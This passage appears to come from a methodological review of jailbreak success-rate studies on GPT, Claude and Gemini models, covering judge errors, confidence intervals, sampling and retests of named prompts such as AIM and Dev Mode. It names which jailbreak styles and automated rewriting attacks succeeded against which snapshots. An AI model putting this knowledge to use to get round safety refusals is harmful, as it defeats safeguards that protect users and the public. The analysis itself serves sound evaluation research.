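As a judge, GPT-4 had a false positive rate of 4.8% and a false negative rate of 13.2%. At these rates, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 46%, and a true rate of 2% as about 6%. Judge error therefore matters most for models that nearly always refuse, where most of the reported successes may be mistakes. These estimates are rough because a judge's error rates depend on the responses, and short, flat refusals are probably easier to classify than long, evasive answers.

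Chu and colleagues, in a study later titled *JailbreakRadar*, also used GPT-4 as the judge. It labelled each response on whether it added anything to the question, whether it contained what the attacker wanted, and whether it showed any willingness, information or steps towards the request. A response counted as a success only if it met all three criteria. The judge matched the human majority on 94.84% of 640 responses. The human annotators also agreed well with one another, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

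That judge did less well in an outside comparison. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published judging methods on two sets of responses that people had labelled. The JailbreakRadar method agreed with the labels noticeably less often than the best methods. Mu replaced GPT-4 with an open-weight model so that all the methods that need a general-purpose model used the same one, which may have hurt some methods more than others. Still, a validation figure for one judge model and one set of responses may not hold for others.

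JADES, which splits a question into weighted parts and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.3% of the responses in one set and 95.2% in the other. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. Mu warns that the researchers who proposed JADES also built one of the two sets, so that set may favour their view of what counts as a success.

When successes are rare, a judge can also agree with people on most responses and still misjudge many of the successes. One of Mu's sets contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, of which human labellers called 73 successful. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it called successes really were. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses, of which 30 were wrong, and missed about 18 real successes. A judge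 that called every response a failure would have agreed with the labels 78% of the time.

Human labels are the best available standard, but they depend on the instructions labelers follow. Some researchers, like Wei and colleagues, ignore whether an answer is accurate, while others ask whether it would help somebody do harm. Because of these differences, two careful labelers can get different success rates from the same responses.

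### Empty jailbreaks

An empty jailbreak is a prompt that stops a model from refusing but doesn't produce a useful answer. The response may open with an enthusiastic promise to help and continue with nonsense, or it may give advice too vague to act on. Souly and colleagues began studying the problem after they tried to reproduce a published attack on GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text.

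Their judge, StrongREJECT, first decides whether the response is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 2 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.375, whereas a keyword rule would count it as a full success.

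To test the StrongREJECT judge, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreak methods and four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword rule overstated the human ratings by an average of 0.484, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, understated them by 0.161. On GPT-3.5, the keyword rule's ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so the methods it rated highest tended to be the ones people rated lowest.

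Souly and colleagues then tested 37 methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. Most failed to produce good answers to the forbidden questions, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective methods used a second language model to rewrite each request, which a fixed template can't do.

The benchmark includes prompts of the kind people share online. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reused its collection and lists AIM and Dev Mode with Rant among the prompts. The scores were usually well below those in the papers that introduced the methods, partly because the judge was stricter and partly, no doubt, because the models were newer. They average answer quality, so they aren't success rates. A score of 0.3 could mean excellent answers to 30% of the questions or poor answers to most of them.

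Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreak prompts also make models less competent. To test this, they sent the prompts to Dolphin, a version of an open-weight model trained not to refuse. Because Dolphin answers without a jailbreak, any loss of quality must come from the prompt's effect on its abilities. They also wrapped 171 harmless multiple-choice questions in the same prompts and sent them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

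This loss is smaller on more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their scores on five multiple-choice science benchmarks (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, which a weak model may fail to decode. The other nine used role play, injected instructions and similar techniques, and are closer to mode-switch prompts. They considerably reduced Haiku 4.5's performance, but the loss fell to single digits from Sonnet 4 onwards. Among these nine, longer prompts tended to reduce performance more, which may matter for developer-mode prompts, as they are unusually long.

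Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak and kept the best score, so an attacker who tries only one would probably see a larger drop in accuracy. It is also easier to answer multiple-choice questions under a distracting prompt than to complete a long practical task. In a preliminary test on such a task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

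The study measures how well a model performs once a jailbreak is in place, not how often a prompt gets past its refusals. For old templates on current models, the refusal rate matters more, because a model that refuses gives no answer to assess. But when a capable model does comply, its answer is less likely to be empty than a 2023 model's was, so empty answers should inflate success rates most for weak models, including small open-weight ones.

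### One response or ten

Angell and colleagues measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary, using 20 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with the 313 StrongREJECT questions to make 10,329 prompts, collected ten responses to each prompt from every model, and scored all the responses with the StrongREJECT judge.

For most prompts, all ten responses got the same score. But for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum, with one response a refusal or worthless and another a complete answer. For about a quarter of prompts, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was at least 0.75. For these prompts, the result of testing a single response depends largely on chance.

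Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but does not always remove it. Angell and colleagues note that GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots gave varying responses even at that setting. Rerunning a temperature-0 test on such a model may therefore produce a slightly different rate.

Researchers who collect several responses to the same prompt have to decide how to combine the scores. Angell and colleagues use the mean score for what they call a jailbreak's strength, and the highest score for its success. The two can differ greatly. If a prompt has a probability *p* of working on each independent try, the probability that it works at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A prompt that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

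In one comparison, Chu and colleagues collected one response per question for most methods, but 50 for a method that varies the model's sampling settings. For that method, they counted a question as a success if any of the 50 responses succeeded. By the same formula, a method that works on 2% of tries would get a 64% success rate. Their figures for the sampling method and for developer-mode templates therefore measure different things. The best of 50 is a fair measure of the risk from a persistent attacker, but only if the other methods get 50 tries as well.

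### Intervals for small samples

Even with a perfect judge, a test with few questions can miss the true rate by a wide margin. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

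Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When Wei and colleagues tested Dev Mode v2 on GPT-4, it succeeded on 17 of 32 requests, so *p* is 0.531. The numerator is 0.591 ± 0.183 and the denominator is 1.120, which gives an interval from about 0.36 to 0.69. The result is compatible with a true success rate on such requests anywhere from just over a third to about two-thirds.

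On Claude v1.3, the same prompt succeeded on none of the 32 questions. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 11%, so this result doesn't rule out a true success rate of 10%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 380 questions with no successes.

The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude are far apart, so the difference between the models is real, at least for requests like these. On Claude, Dev Mode with Rant succeeded on three requests and Dev Mode v2 on none, but this is poor evidence that the longer prompt worked better, because the interval for Dev Mode with Rant, 0.03 to 0.24, overlaps the one for Dev Mode v2. Even AIM's lead over Dev Mode v2 on GPT-4, 24 requests against 17, is uncertain, since AIM's interval of 0.58 to 0.87 also overlaps the one for Dev Mode v2.

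Repeating questions narrows the margin of error less than adding new ones. Suppose a template succeeds on half of 200 attempts. If these are 200 different questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. If they are 40 questions asked five times each, and each question always gets the same result, there are only 40 observations and the margin is about 15 points. Most tests fall somewhere in between. Angell and colleagues found no variation between repeated attempts for most prompts. Their rate of 0.989 for developer mode comes from 1,950 attempts on 390 questions, which probably contain much less information than 1,950 different questions would.

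A confidence interval covers only variation from random sampling. It doesn't account for judge errors or badly chosen questions, and it is too optimistic for a template that researchers picked as the best of 55 after testing.

### What comes before the prompt

Most jailbreak tests begin with an empty conversation. Park and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether this affects the result. They used three automated attacks, none of them a mode-switch prompt, on seven open-weight models and 50 AdvBench requests. They created each attack prompt with no system prompt, then sent the identical text again after each of five system prompts describing an assistant with a particular personality, such as conscientious or agreeable. The temperature was 0, and a response counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the maximum rating of 10.

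On Llama-2-7B, one of the attacks succeeded on 2% of the requests (1 request) with no system prompt and on 58% (29 requests) when the system prompt described a conscientious assistant. The intervals, roughly 0 to 11% and 44 to 71%, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A system prompt could also lower the success rate. Another attack fell from 54% to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B when the system prompt described an agreeable assistant. Without an attack, none of the system prompts led any model to answer a request.

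Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. The researchers took 15 role prompts from a public collection and tested them on two models with one attack. On Llama-2-13B, the attack's success rate was 14% without a system prompt, 64% with the philosophy tutor prompt and 4% with the performance engineer prompt.

Park and colleagues emphasise that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, but chance alone could produce about as many. If the six conditions differed only by chance, the one without a system prompt would have the highest rate about one time in six, so at least one of the other five would beat it in about 17 or 18 combinations. The evidence for the effect comes from the large changes, and some models hardly changed. Under the attack that produced the jump from 2% to 58%, the success rate on Vicuna-7B stayed between 94% and 98%.

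The jump did not recur on two other question sets, where Llama-2-7B answered none of the questions in any condition. Park and colleagues scored these sets with a keyword rule, which usually overstates success, so the zeros are hard to dismiss. The description of an extraverted assistant had a more consistent effect, lowering the same attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B on all three sets, from 90% to 38%, from 97% to 69% and from 90% to 60%. The preceding text can therefore change the rate considerably, but nobody could have predicted the size or direction of the change from the text alone.

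This is a reason not to treat API tests of mode-switch prompts as tests of the chatbot itself, because a consumer chatbot has its own system prompt and an API test may have none. Park and colleagues did not test closed models or long conversations, so the size of the effect in those cases is unknown.

### Checking a reported rate

- Look for the baseline rate on the same questions.
- Find out what counted as a success. If the judge was a keyword rule, the true rate may be half the reported one. If it was a model, compare the reported rate with the judge's false positive rate.
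- Check whether the figure is an average over responses or counts the best of several tries.
- Count the questions rather than the attempts, and work out the interval. With 32 questions, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 16 points either way.
- Check whether the researchers named the template in advance or picked the winner afterwards.
- Note the model's snapshot and the system prompt, if the researchers give them.

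## Success rates across GPT releases

Researchers can only tell whether a jailbreak prompt has weakened by sending the same text to a later version of the model. Four studies did this, or something close to it, with OpenAI's models in 2023 and early 2024. On average, GPT-3.5 remained as vulnerable as before until the November 2023 snapshot, on which most well-known prompts failed. GPT-4 had already become more resistant in June 2023. The studies are not fully independent, since the same three researchers worked on two of them, and a third study took its questions and prompts from one of those two.

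### AIM in March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues tested a jailbreak when they compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and sent each one once on its own and once inside the AIM template. They set the temperature to 0.1 and labelled every response by hand. The table shows how often each snapshot gave a direct answer.

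| Snapshot | Plain question | With AIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

The 95% interval for GPT-4 with AIM runs from 69% to 85% in March and from 23% to 41% in June, so chance cannot explain the fall. The GPT-3.5 result changed by four questions, which could be chance. The March figures are close to those of Wei and colleagues, who measured 75% on GPT-4 and 97% on GPT-3.5 with a different set of requests.

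Part of the fall in AIM's success rate on GPT-4 reflects questions the model answered without any jailbreak. Assuming AIM never turned an answer into a refusal, it got answers to 57 of the 79 questions (72%) that GPT-4 otherwise refused in March, and to 26 of the 95 (27%) that it otherwise refused in June. AIM therefore lost most of its effect on GPT-4 in three months.

AIM is a persona prompt, not a mode-switch prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about developer-mode prompts. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against role play in general, which would have weakened both kinds of prompt, or against AIM in particular, the prompt with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat.

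Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June. Their other tests suggest a second explanation, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions of any kind. When they told it to answer sensitive questions without saying "sorry" or "as an AI model", it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Its response rate on 1,506 questions from public opinion polls also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%.

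A jailbreak template is a long list of instructions, so a model that ignores more instructions should be harder to jailbreak even if its training on harmful requests has not improved. GPT-4 did become more cautious, because the share of questions it answered without a template also fell, from 21% to 5%. But nobody has measured how much of AIM's decline came from caution and how much from weaker instruction following.

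### GPT-3.5 from March to November 2023

Shen and colleagues tested a much larger set of prompts on three GPT-3.5 snapshots, dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. Each time, they used the same 390 questions, the 55 prompts from the 11 large communities and the 129 little-known prompts from the small ones.

| Snapshot | No jailbreak prompt | 55 well-known prompts, average | Best of the 55 | 129 little-known prompts, average | Best of the 129 |
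|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| June | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| November | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The success rate of the well-known prompts fell by only 1.4 percentage points between March and June. This is consistent with the 96% success rate that Chen and colleagues measured for AIM on the June version of GPT-3.5. AIM's success rate on GPT-4 fell by more than half over the same period, so OpenAI seems to have strengthened GPT-4 first.

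In November the average success rate for the well-known jailbreak prompts fell to 0.103, while the rate without a jailbreak prompt stayed at about 0.41. OpenAI had changed how the model responded to the templates without making it stricter overall about the questions themselves. A forbidden question asked plainly was now about four times as likely to get an answer as one put inside a well-known jailbreak prompt.

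On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 prompts had success rates below 0.1. The mean across all 55 was 0.103, so even if those 39 never succeeded, the other 16 averaged at most about 0.35 (55 × 0.103 ÷ 16), which is below the rate for the plain question. The best prompt's success rate was only six percentage points above the plain question's.

Shen and colleagues do not give separate November rates for each community. Five of the 55 prompts came from the developer-mode community, and the best of the 55 succeeded 47.7% of the time in November, so no developer-mode prompt in the sample can have done better than that. One of the five had reached 99.4% in March. Its November rate was probably much lower than 47.7%, because the researchers report that the prompts with rates below 10% included the ones that had worked best on earlier snapshots.

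The little-known prompts were slightly less effective than the well-known ones in March and June, but slightly more effective in November. Three of the 129 still had success rates above 0.8, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI had concentrated on the most widely circulated prompts, but Shen and colleagues could only infer what the company had done. They suggest that it added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, partly because the November snapshot refused even harmless questions inside these templates.

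The safeguard was probably not an ordinary filter that checks the model's answers. The researchers tested three such external filters on the March snapshot. Two cut the average success rate of the 55 prompts by 0.019 and 0.030, and the most effective, OpenAI's own moderation tool, cut it by 0.091. The drop between June and November was 0.568, about six times as large. The moderation tool lowered the success rate of the single best prompt by 0.431, but that prompt still succeeded more than half the time.

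Shen and colleagues also suggest that the original DAN community stopped spreading after October 2023 because OpenAI kept patching its models. Their snapshot tests only weakly support this, because the community's last prompt predates the November snapshot and the June snapshot had barely reduced the success rates. The ChatGPT website may have changed before the dated snapshots did, but users may also have moved to newer prompts for other reasons. The last developer-mode prompt appeared nine days after the date of the snapshot on which most of the prompts failed.

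### A second measurement of the November snapshot

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, also tested hand-written jailbreak prompts on the November version of GPT-3.5, for comparison with a new attack method. The hand-written prompts succeeded on 51.3% of the questions, five times the average that Shen and colleagues reported. Both studies used the same 390 questions and took their prompts from the same research group's collection, so something else must explain the difference.

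| | Shen and colleagues | Takemoto |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 55, each sent with every question | 24 for each question |
| Unit counted | Each response | Each question, if any of its prompts worked |
| Judge | ChatGLM | GPT-3.5 |
| Rate without a prompt | 41.6% of responses | 34.4% of questions, 25 tries each |
| Rate with prompts | 10.3% of responses | 51.3% of questions |

The success rates differ mainly because Takemoto counted a question as a success if at least one of the 24 prompts worked on it, whereas Shen and colleagues averaged over all responses. If every prompt had a 10.3% chance of working on every question, independently of the others, at least one of the 24 would work about 93% of the time (1 − 0.897^24). The actual figure was much lower because the successes were concentrated on certain questions, and all 24 prompts failed on many of the others.

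The two studies also used different judges. Without a jailbreak prompt, Takemoto sent each question 25 times and counted it as a success if any response answered it. This should give at least as high a rate as averaging single responses, but Takemoto's rate was 34.4%, against 41.6% in the other study. Both used the same questions and snapshot, so the most likely explanation is that Takemoto's GPT-3.5 judge was stricter than the ChatGLM judge. If so, the gap between the two results with jailbreak prompts would have been even larger had both studies used the same judge.

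The prompts were not identical either. Takemoto took three from each of eight communities, while the final version of the other study has 11 communities, so Takemoto's prompts apparently came from an earlier, smaller edition of the collection. Older prompts had probably been circulating for longer when OpenAI trained the November snapshot, which should have made them less effective, if anything, so this difference does not help explain why Takemoto's figure is higher.

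The mix of questions matters most for interpreting the 51.3%. The published rates for the 13 categories can be averaged separately for the six that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly refused in spring 2023 and for the other seven. The last two columns show Takemoto's results from the same test on the November 2023 preview of GPT-4.

| Categories | GPT-3.5, no prompt | GPT-3.5, any of 24 prompts | GPT-4, no prompt | GPT-4, any of 24 prompts |
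|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six mostly refused | 5% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| Other seven | 60% | 82% | 64% | 61% |
| All 13 | 34.4% | 51.3% | 46.9% | 35.4% |

The 14% is approximate because the published rate for malware, 8.7%, is impossible with 30 questions. Even so, the jailbreak prompts did very little on the questions that matter most. With 24 attempts at each question, an attacker using the November version of GPT-3.5 got answers to about one in seven questions in the refused categories. In March, the average prompt tested by Shen and colleagues got answers to about 60% of such questions in a single attempt. Most of the 51.3% comes from subjects such as legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model often discussed even without a jailbreak.

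On GPT-4, the prompts lowered the success rate. Takemoto evidently asked GPT-4 only ten questions per category, since the published category rates are all multiples of 10% and the totals fit 130 questions. In the six mostly refused categories, at least one of the 24 prompts worked on 3 of 60 questions, while asking plainly up to 25 times worked on 16. The November versions of both models thus resisted old hand-written prompts, although the results do not show which of the 24 claimed a developer mode.

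### Developer-mode prompts in JailbreakRadar

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports separate success rates for two developer-mode prompts. It compares 17 jailbreak methods under the same conditions. Three are the hand-written prompts with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat: AIM, Dev Mode v2 and "Devmoderanti", which is apparently the prompt Wei and colleagues called Dev Mode with Rant. Four methods disguise the question, nine use software to search for or write prompts, and one changes only the settings that control how the model chooses its words.

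To choose their questions, the researchers combined the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories of forbidden use. They took some questions from earlier collections, generated others with a language model, and screened them by hand until they had ten for each category, or 160 in all. Two people checked that every question belonged in its category.

Many of the questions are mild. Without a jailbreak, the nine tested models answered on average at least 78% of the questions in six of the 16 categories, including political activities, adult content and impersonation, and at most 34% in the other ten. A model that answered every question in those six categories and none in the others would have a baseline of 37.5%, close to GPT-4's 38%.

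The next table compares the results with those of Wei and colleagues from late April and early May 2023, before OpenAI released the June snapshots.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | GPT-3.5, JailbreakRadar | GPT-4, spring 2023 | GPT-4, JailbreakRadar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev Mode v2 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Dev Mode with Rant | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| AIM | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
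| No jailbreak prompt | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The JailbreakRadar figures almost certainly describe June 2023 snapshots, although the paper appeared in 2025. The researchers used the undated model names gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. According to the earlier edition of the study, gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to the June snapshot until 16 February 2024, and gpt-4 did so throughout the retests. Hand-written prompts stopped working well on GPT-3.5 after that date, so the 0.99 rate for AIM must come from the earlier period. The 2025 edition repeats the GPT figures.

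On GPT-4, Dev Mode with Rant had a success rate of 0.08, far below the 0.38 for plain questions. The template itself must have led GPT-4 to refuse most of the questions it would otherwise have answered. Dev Mode v2 also claims a developer mode, and in the spring the two prompts' results had differed by only one request out of 32. But Dev Mode v2 had a success rate of 0.51 on GPT-4, so the mode claim alone does not explain why GPT-4 refused Dev Mode with Rant.

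Dev Mode v2 had a success rate of 0.53 on GPT-4 in the spring and 0.51 in a later test, but the later test had much easier questions. GPT-4 answered 38% of them without a jailbreak. If Dev Mode v2 also got answers to all of those, its other successes, 13 points, came from the remaining 62% of questions, a success rate of 21%. This is a minimum, because if the prompt made GPT-4 refuse some of the mild questions, its success rate on the difficult ones must have been higher. The two similar figures don't show whether the prompt had become less effective on requests that GPT-4 normally refused.

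The same calculation helps explain why AIM scored 0.62 in *JailbreakRadar* but only 0.31 on the June version of GPT-4 in the test by Chen and colleagues. On the *JailbreakRadar* questions that GPT-4 would have refused, AIM's minimum success rate is (0.62 − 0.38) ÷ 0.62, or 39%. Making the two sets of questions more comparable in this way removes most of the gap, and 39% is within the 95% interval for Chen and colleagues' result.

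On GPT-3.5, Dev Mode v2's success rate was 25 points lower than in the spring and Dev Mode with Rant's was 24 points lower, although the questions were easier. AIM stayed at nearly 100%, but a stricter judge or harder questions would probably have lowered its rate. The developer-mode drops may mean that OpenAI made GPT-3.5 more resistant to those prompts in June, even though the average for all well-known prompts barely changed.

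The evidence is at most suggestive. The 95% interval for Dev Mode v2 runs from 0.61 to 0.89 in the spring and from 0.45 to 0.61 in the later test, so the two barely miss overlapping. The judge in *JailbreakRadar* was also stricter than Wei and colleagues about whether an answer was useful. If developer-mode prompts produced vague answers more often than AIM did, the stricter standard would have lowered their success rates more than AIM's.

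More elaborate attacks succeeded more often than the developer-mode prompts on the same version of GPT-4. Two methods in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites each request had success rates of 0.80 and 0.71. GPT-4 was therefore still easy to jailbreak in general, and the 0.08 rate for Dev Mode with Rant reflects the weakness of that template more than the safety of the model.

### Fortnightly retests in early 2024

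The earlier edition of the study also tracked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over time. Chu and colleagues repeated the attacks every two weeks, using only methods that need no access to a model's internals. They kept requesting both models by their undated names, as many developers did, so each test measured whichever version OpenAI supplied under that name on the test date.

On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 model name from the June 2023 snapshot to one dated 25 January 2024, and the success rates of all the attacks except one declined. The researchers describe the hand-written prompts, including both developer-mode prompts, as effectively mitigated from then on. Success rates were more stable for attacks that use software to write new prompts.

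The date also shows that users of the undated name, gpt-3.5-turbo, got the new safeguards late. From 6 November 2023, OpenAI had a snapshot that resisted most well-known jailbreak prompts, and it had announced that gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to that snapshot on 11 December. But by this account, the name still pointed to the less resistant June snapshot two months after the planned switch, more than three months after the November snapshot became available.

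GPT-4's rates were much steadier, as one would expect if the name pointed to the June snapshot throughout. Chu and colleagues saw only minor declines, for Dev Mode v2 and one method that disguises the question. They suspect that OpenAI made small updates to the model without changing its name, and they explain small changes in the GPT-3.5 rates after February the same way.

A fixed model could have produced the same fluctuations, though unannounced updates are also possible. With 160 questions and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way if every test uses new questions. Repeating the same questions should reduce this variation but not remove it. The retests would need several runs on each date to distinguish a small update from noise. The February drop on GPT-3.5 is more convincing evidence of a real change because it affected nearly every attack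 at once and coincided with a known change of snapshot.

The steady results for gpt-4 also contrast with Takemoto's result for the November 2023 preview of GPT-4. Dev Mode v2 alone succeeded on 51% of the JailbreakRadar questions on the June snapshot, while 24 hand-written prompts together succeeded on only 35% of a set with a higher baseline rate on the November preview. The questions and judges differed, but the change is in the same direction as for GPT-3.5, whose November 2023 and January 2024 versions resisted such prompts much better than the June one. For both models, the older snapshot was still in use after the newer one came out.

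### After January 2024

The most recent success rates these four studies report for individual developer-mode prompts are for the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For November 2023, they give only an upper limit of 47.7% on the success rate for GPT-3.5. For January 2024, the researchers say only that the hand-written prompts had been mitigated. None of the studies tested AIM or a developer-mode prompt on GPT-4o, GPT-5 or a later OpenAI model.

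In 2024, Souly and colleagues tested jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, and only two averaged above 0.5 for answer quality. If they ran AIM and Dev Mode with Rant on that model, those prompts presumably scored 0.5 or lower, which could mean anything from complete failure to moderately useful answers.

An overall figure for a newer model's resistance to jailbreaks can't be compared with the results for earlier GPT releases unless the prompts tested are named, because success rates vary widely by prompt. In *JailbreakRadar*, success rates on a single version of GPT-4 ranged from 0.08 for one developer-mode prompt to 0.80 for an attack that rewrites each request.

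The earlier figures can't be extrapolated to current models either, because they did not follow a steady trend. The average success rate of well-known prompts on GPT-3.5 fell by about one percentage point between the March and June snapshots, then by 57 between June and November. Each change depended on what OpenAI did to that version, and OpenAI did not announce the safeguard that Shen and colleagues inferred from the November results.

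## Success rates across Claude releases and other closed models

OpenAI's models became more resistant to well-known jailbreak prompts in steps. The published tests don't show a similar decline in success rates across Claude releases. Mode-switch prompts almost never worked on Claude v1.3 in May 2023, and hand-written jailbreak prompts had success rates close to zero on the next two versions.

Claude is a closed model, which means people can use it only through a vendor's service and cannot download its parameters. The versions of Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Amazon's Nova that researchers have tested alongside it are also closed.

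### Before Claude v1.3

Anthropic announced Claude v1.3 on 18 April 2023 as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". That implies earlier versions were easier to jailbreak, but the announcement gave no rate. Wei and colleagues tested v1.3 and no earlier version, so their results can't show how often a developer-mode prompt worked on Claude before April 2023.

On Claude v1.3, the better of the two developer-mode prompts succeeded on only three of 32 requests. Chance alone could easily have produced a fall from three successes to none on a later version. If mode-switch prompts ever worked well on Claude, most of the decline must therefore have come before v1.3.

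### Claude 1, 2 and 2.1

In February 2024, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, including Claude 1, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Of its 400 text requests, 200 are "standard" requests that stand alone and 100 ask for copyrighted text. The other 100 are "contextual" requests that come with background material, such as a profile of the voter a misleading email should persuade.

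One of the 18 methods uses a fixed set of in-the-wild templates collected by Shen and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues describe these templates as similar to DAN, so the results mainly concern persona prompts and apply to mode claims only to the extent that the templates contain them. As a baseline, the researchers also sent each request without a template. A response counted as a success if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if the result was wrong, so the rates measure whether models refused, not how well they carried out the requests.

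The table shows the share of standard and contextual requests that each closed model answered. It leaves out the copyright requests, which had a much stricter test for success because the response had to contain the protected text itself.

| Model | Standard, no template | Standard, with templates | Contextual, no template | Contextual, with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 16.0% | 6.0% |
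| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 16.5% | 25.9% | 43.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 35.0% | 2.7% | 62.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 52.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.0% | 1.5% | 20.0% | 6.7% |

Over all 400 requests, the templates succeeded 2.4% of the time on Claude 1 and 0.3% on both Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Much of the drop after Claude 1 came from the contextual requests, and Claude 2 also answered far fewer of those than Claude 1 when the researchers sent them without a template. Anthropic seems to have made Claude 2 stricter about the requests themselves, which lowered the rate with templates too.

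The published rates also limit how well any single template can have worked. On the 100 copyright requests, nearly every model's rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which implies five attempts per request. Five attempts at each of the 200 standard requests would be 1,000 per model, of which 14 succeeded on Claude 1, none on Claude 2 and one on Claude 2.1. If the researchers sent the same five templates with every request, the best one succeeded on at most 7% of the standard requests on Claude 1 and 0.5% on Claude 2.1.

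The judge, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, agreed with human labels on 93.2% of 600 responses. The 14 successes it found on Claude 1 are probably mostly real, even though that 1.4% success rate is well below the judge's error rate of nearly 7%. The judge found no successes in about 1,000 responses from Claude 2, so it evidently seldom mistook Claude's refusals for answers.

Automated attacks give better evidence than hand-written templates that Claude became harder to jailbreak between versions, because the templates had hardly worked to begin with. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on 13.0% of the standard requests on Claude 1, 2.0% on Claude 2 and 2.5% on Claude 2.1. Another method, which adds strings of characters that software has optimised on open-weight models, succeeded on 11.0%, 1.2% and 1.1% for the same three versions.

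The "Claude 1" row can't be matched exactly with the earlier tests. Mazeika and colleagues don't say which snapshot they used, so it may not be v1.3, and their requests and templates differ from those of Wei and colleagues. Both studies found very low rates, but comparing 9% for one developer-mode prompt in 2023 with 1.4% for a set of templates in 2024 would give a false impression of progress.

### Gemini and GPT on the same requests

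Mazeika and colleagues sent the same requests and templates to all the models, so their results allow some comparison between vendors. Claude answered the fewest requests, with or without templates. Gemini Pro answered about one standard request in nine, and the templates did not change that rate.

On standard requests, the templates clearly helped on only one closed model, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, where they raised the success rate from 16.5% to 25.9%. The November snapshot answered 35.0% of the same requests without a template but 2.7% with one. Shen and colleagues had found the same pattern with their own questions and a different judge, though their templates came from the same collection.

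A low average success rate for a few templates doesn't rule out a strong prompt. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 answered 3.9% of standard requests with HarmBench's templates, but with AIM, Chen and colleagues got direct answers from the same snapshot to 31% of their sensitive questions. Evidently HarmBench's templates were weaker than AIM, its requests were harder, or both. This could also explain the low rates for Claude, but AIM had also failed on all 317 additional requests that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude v1.3.

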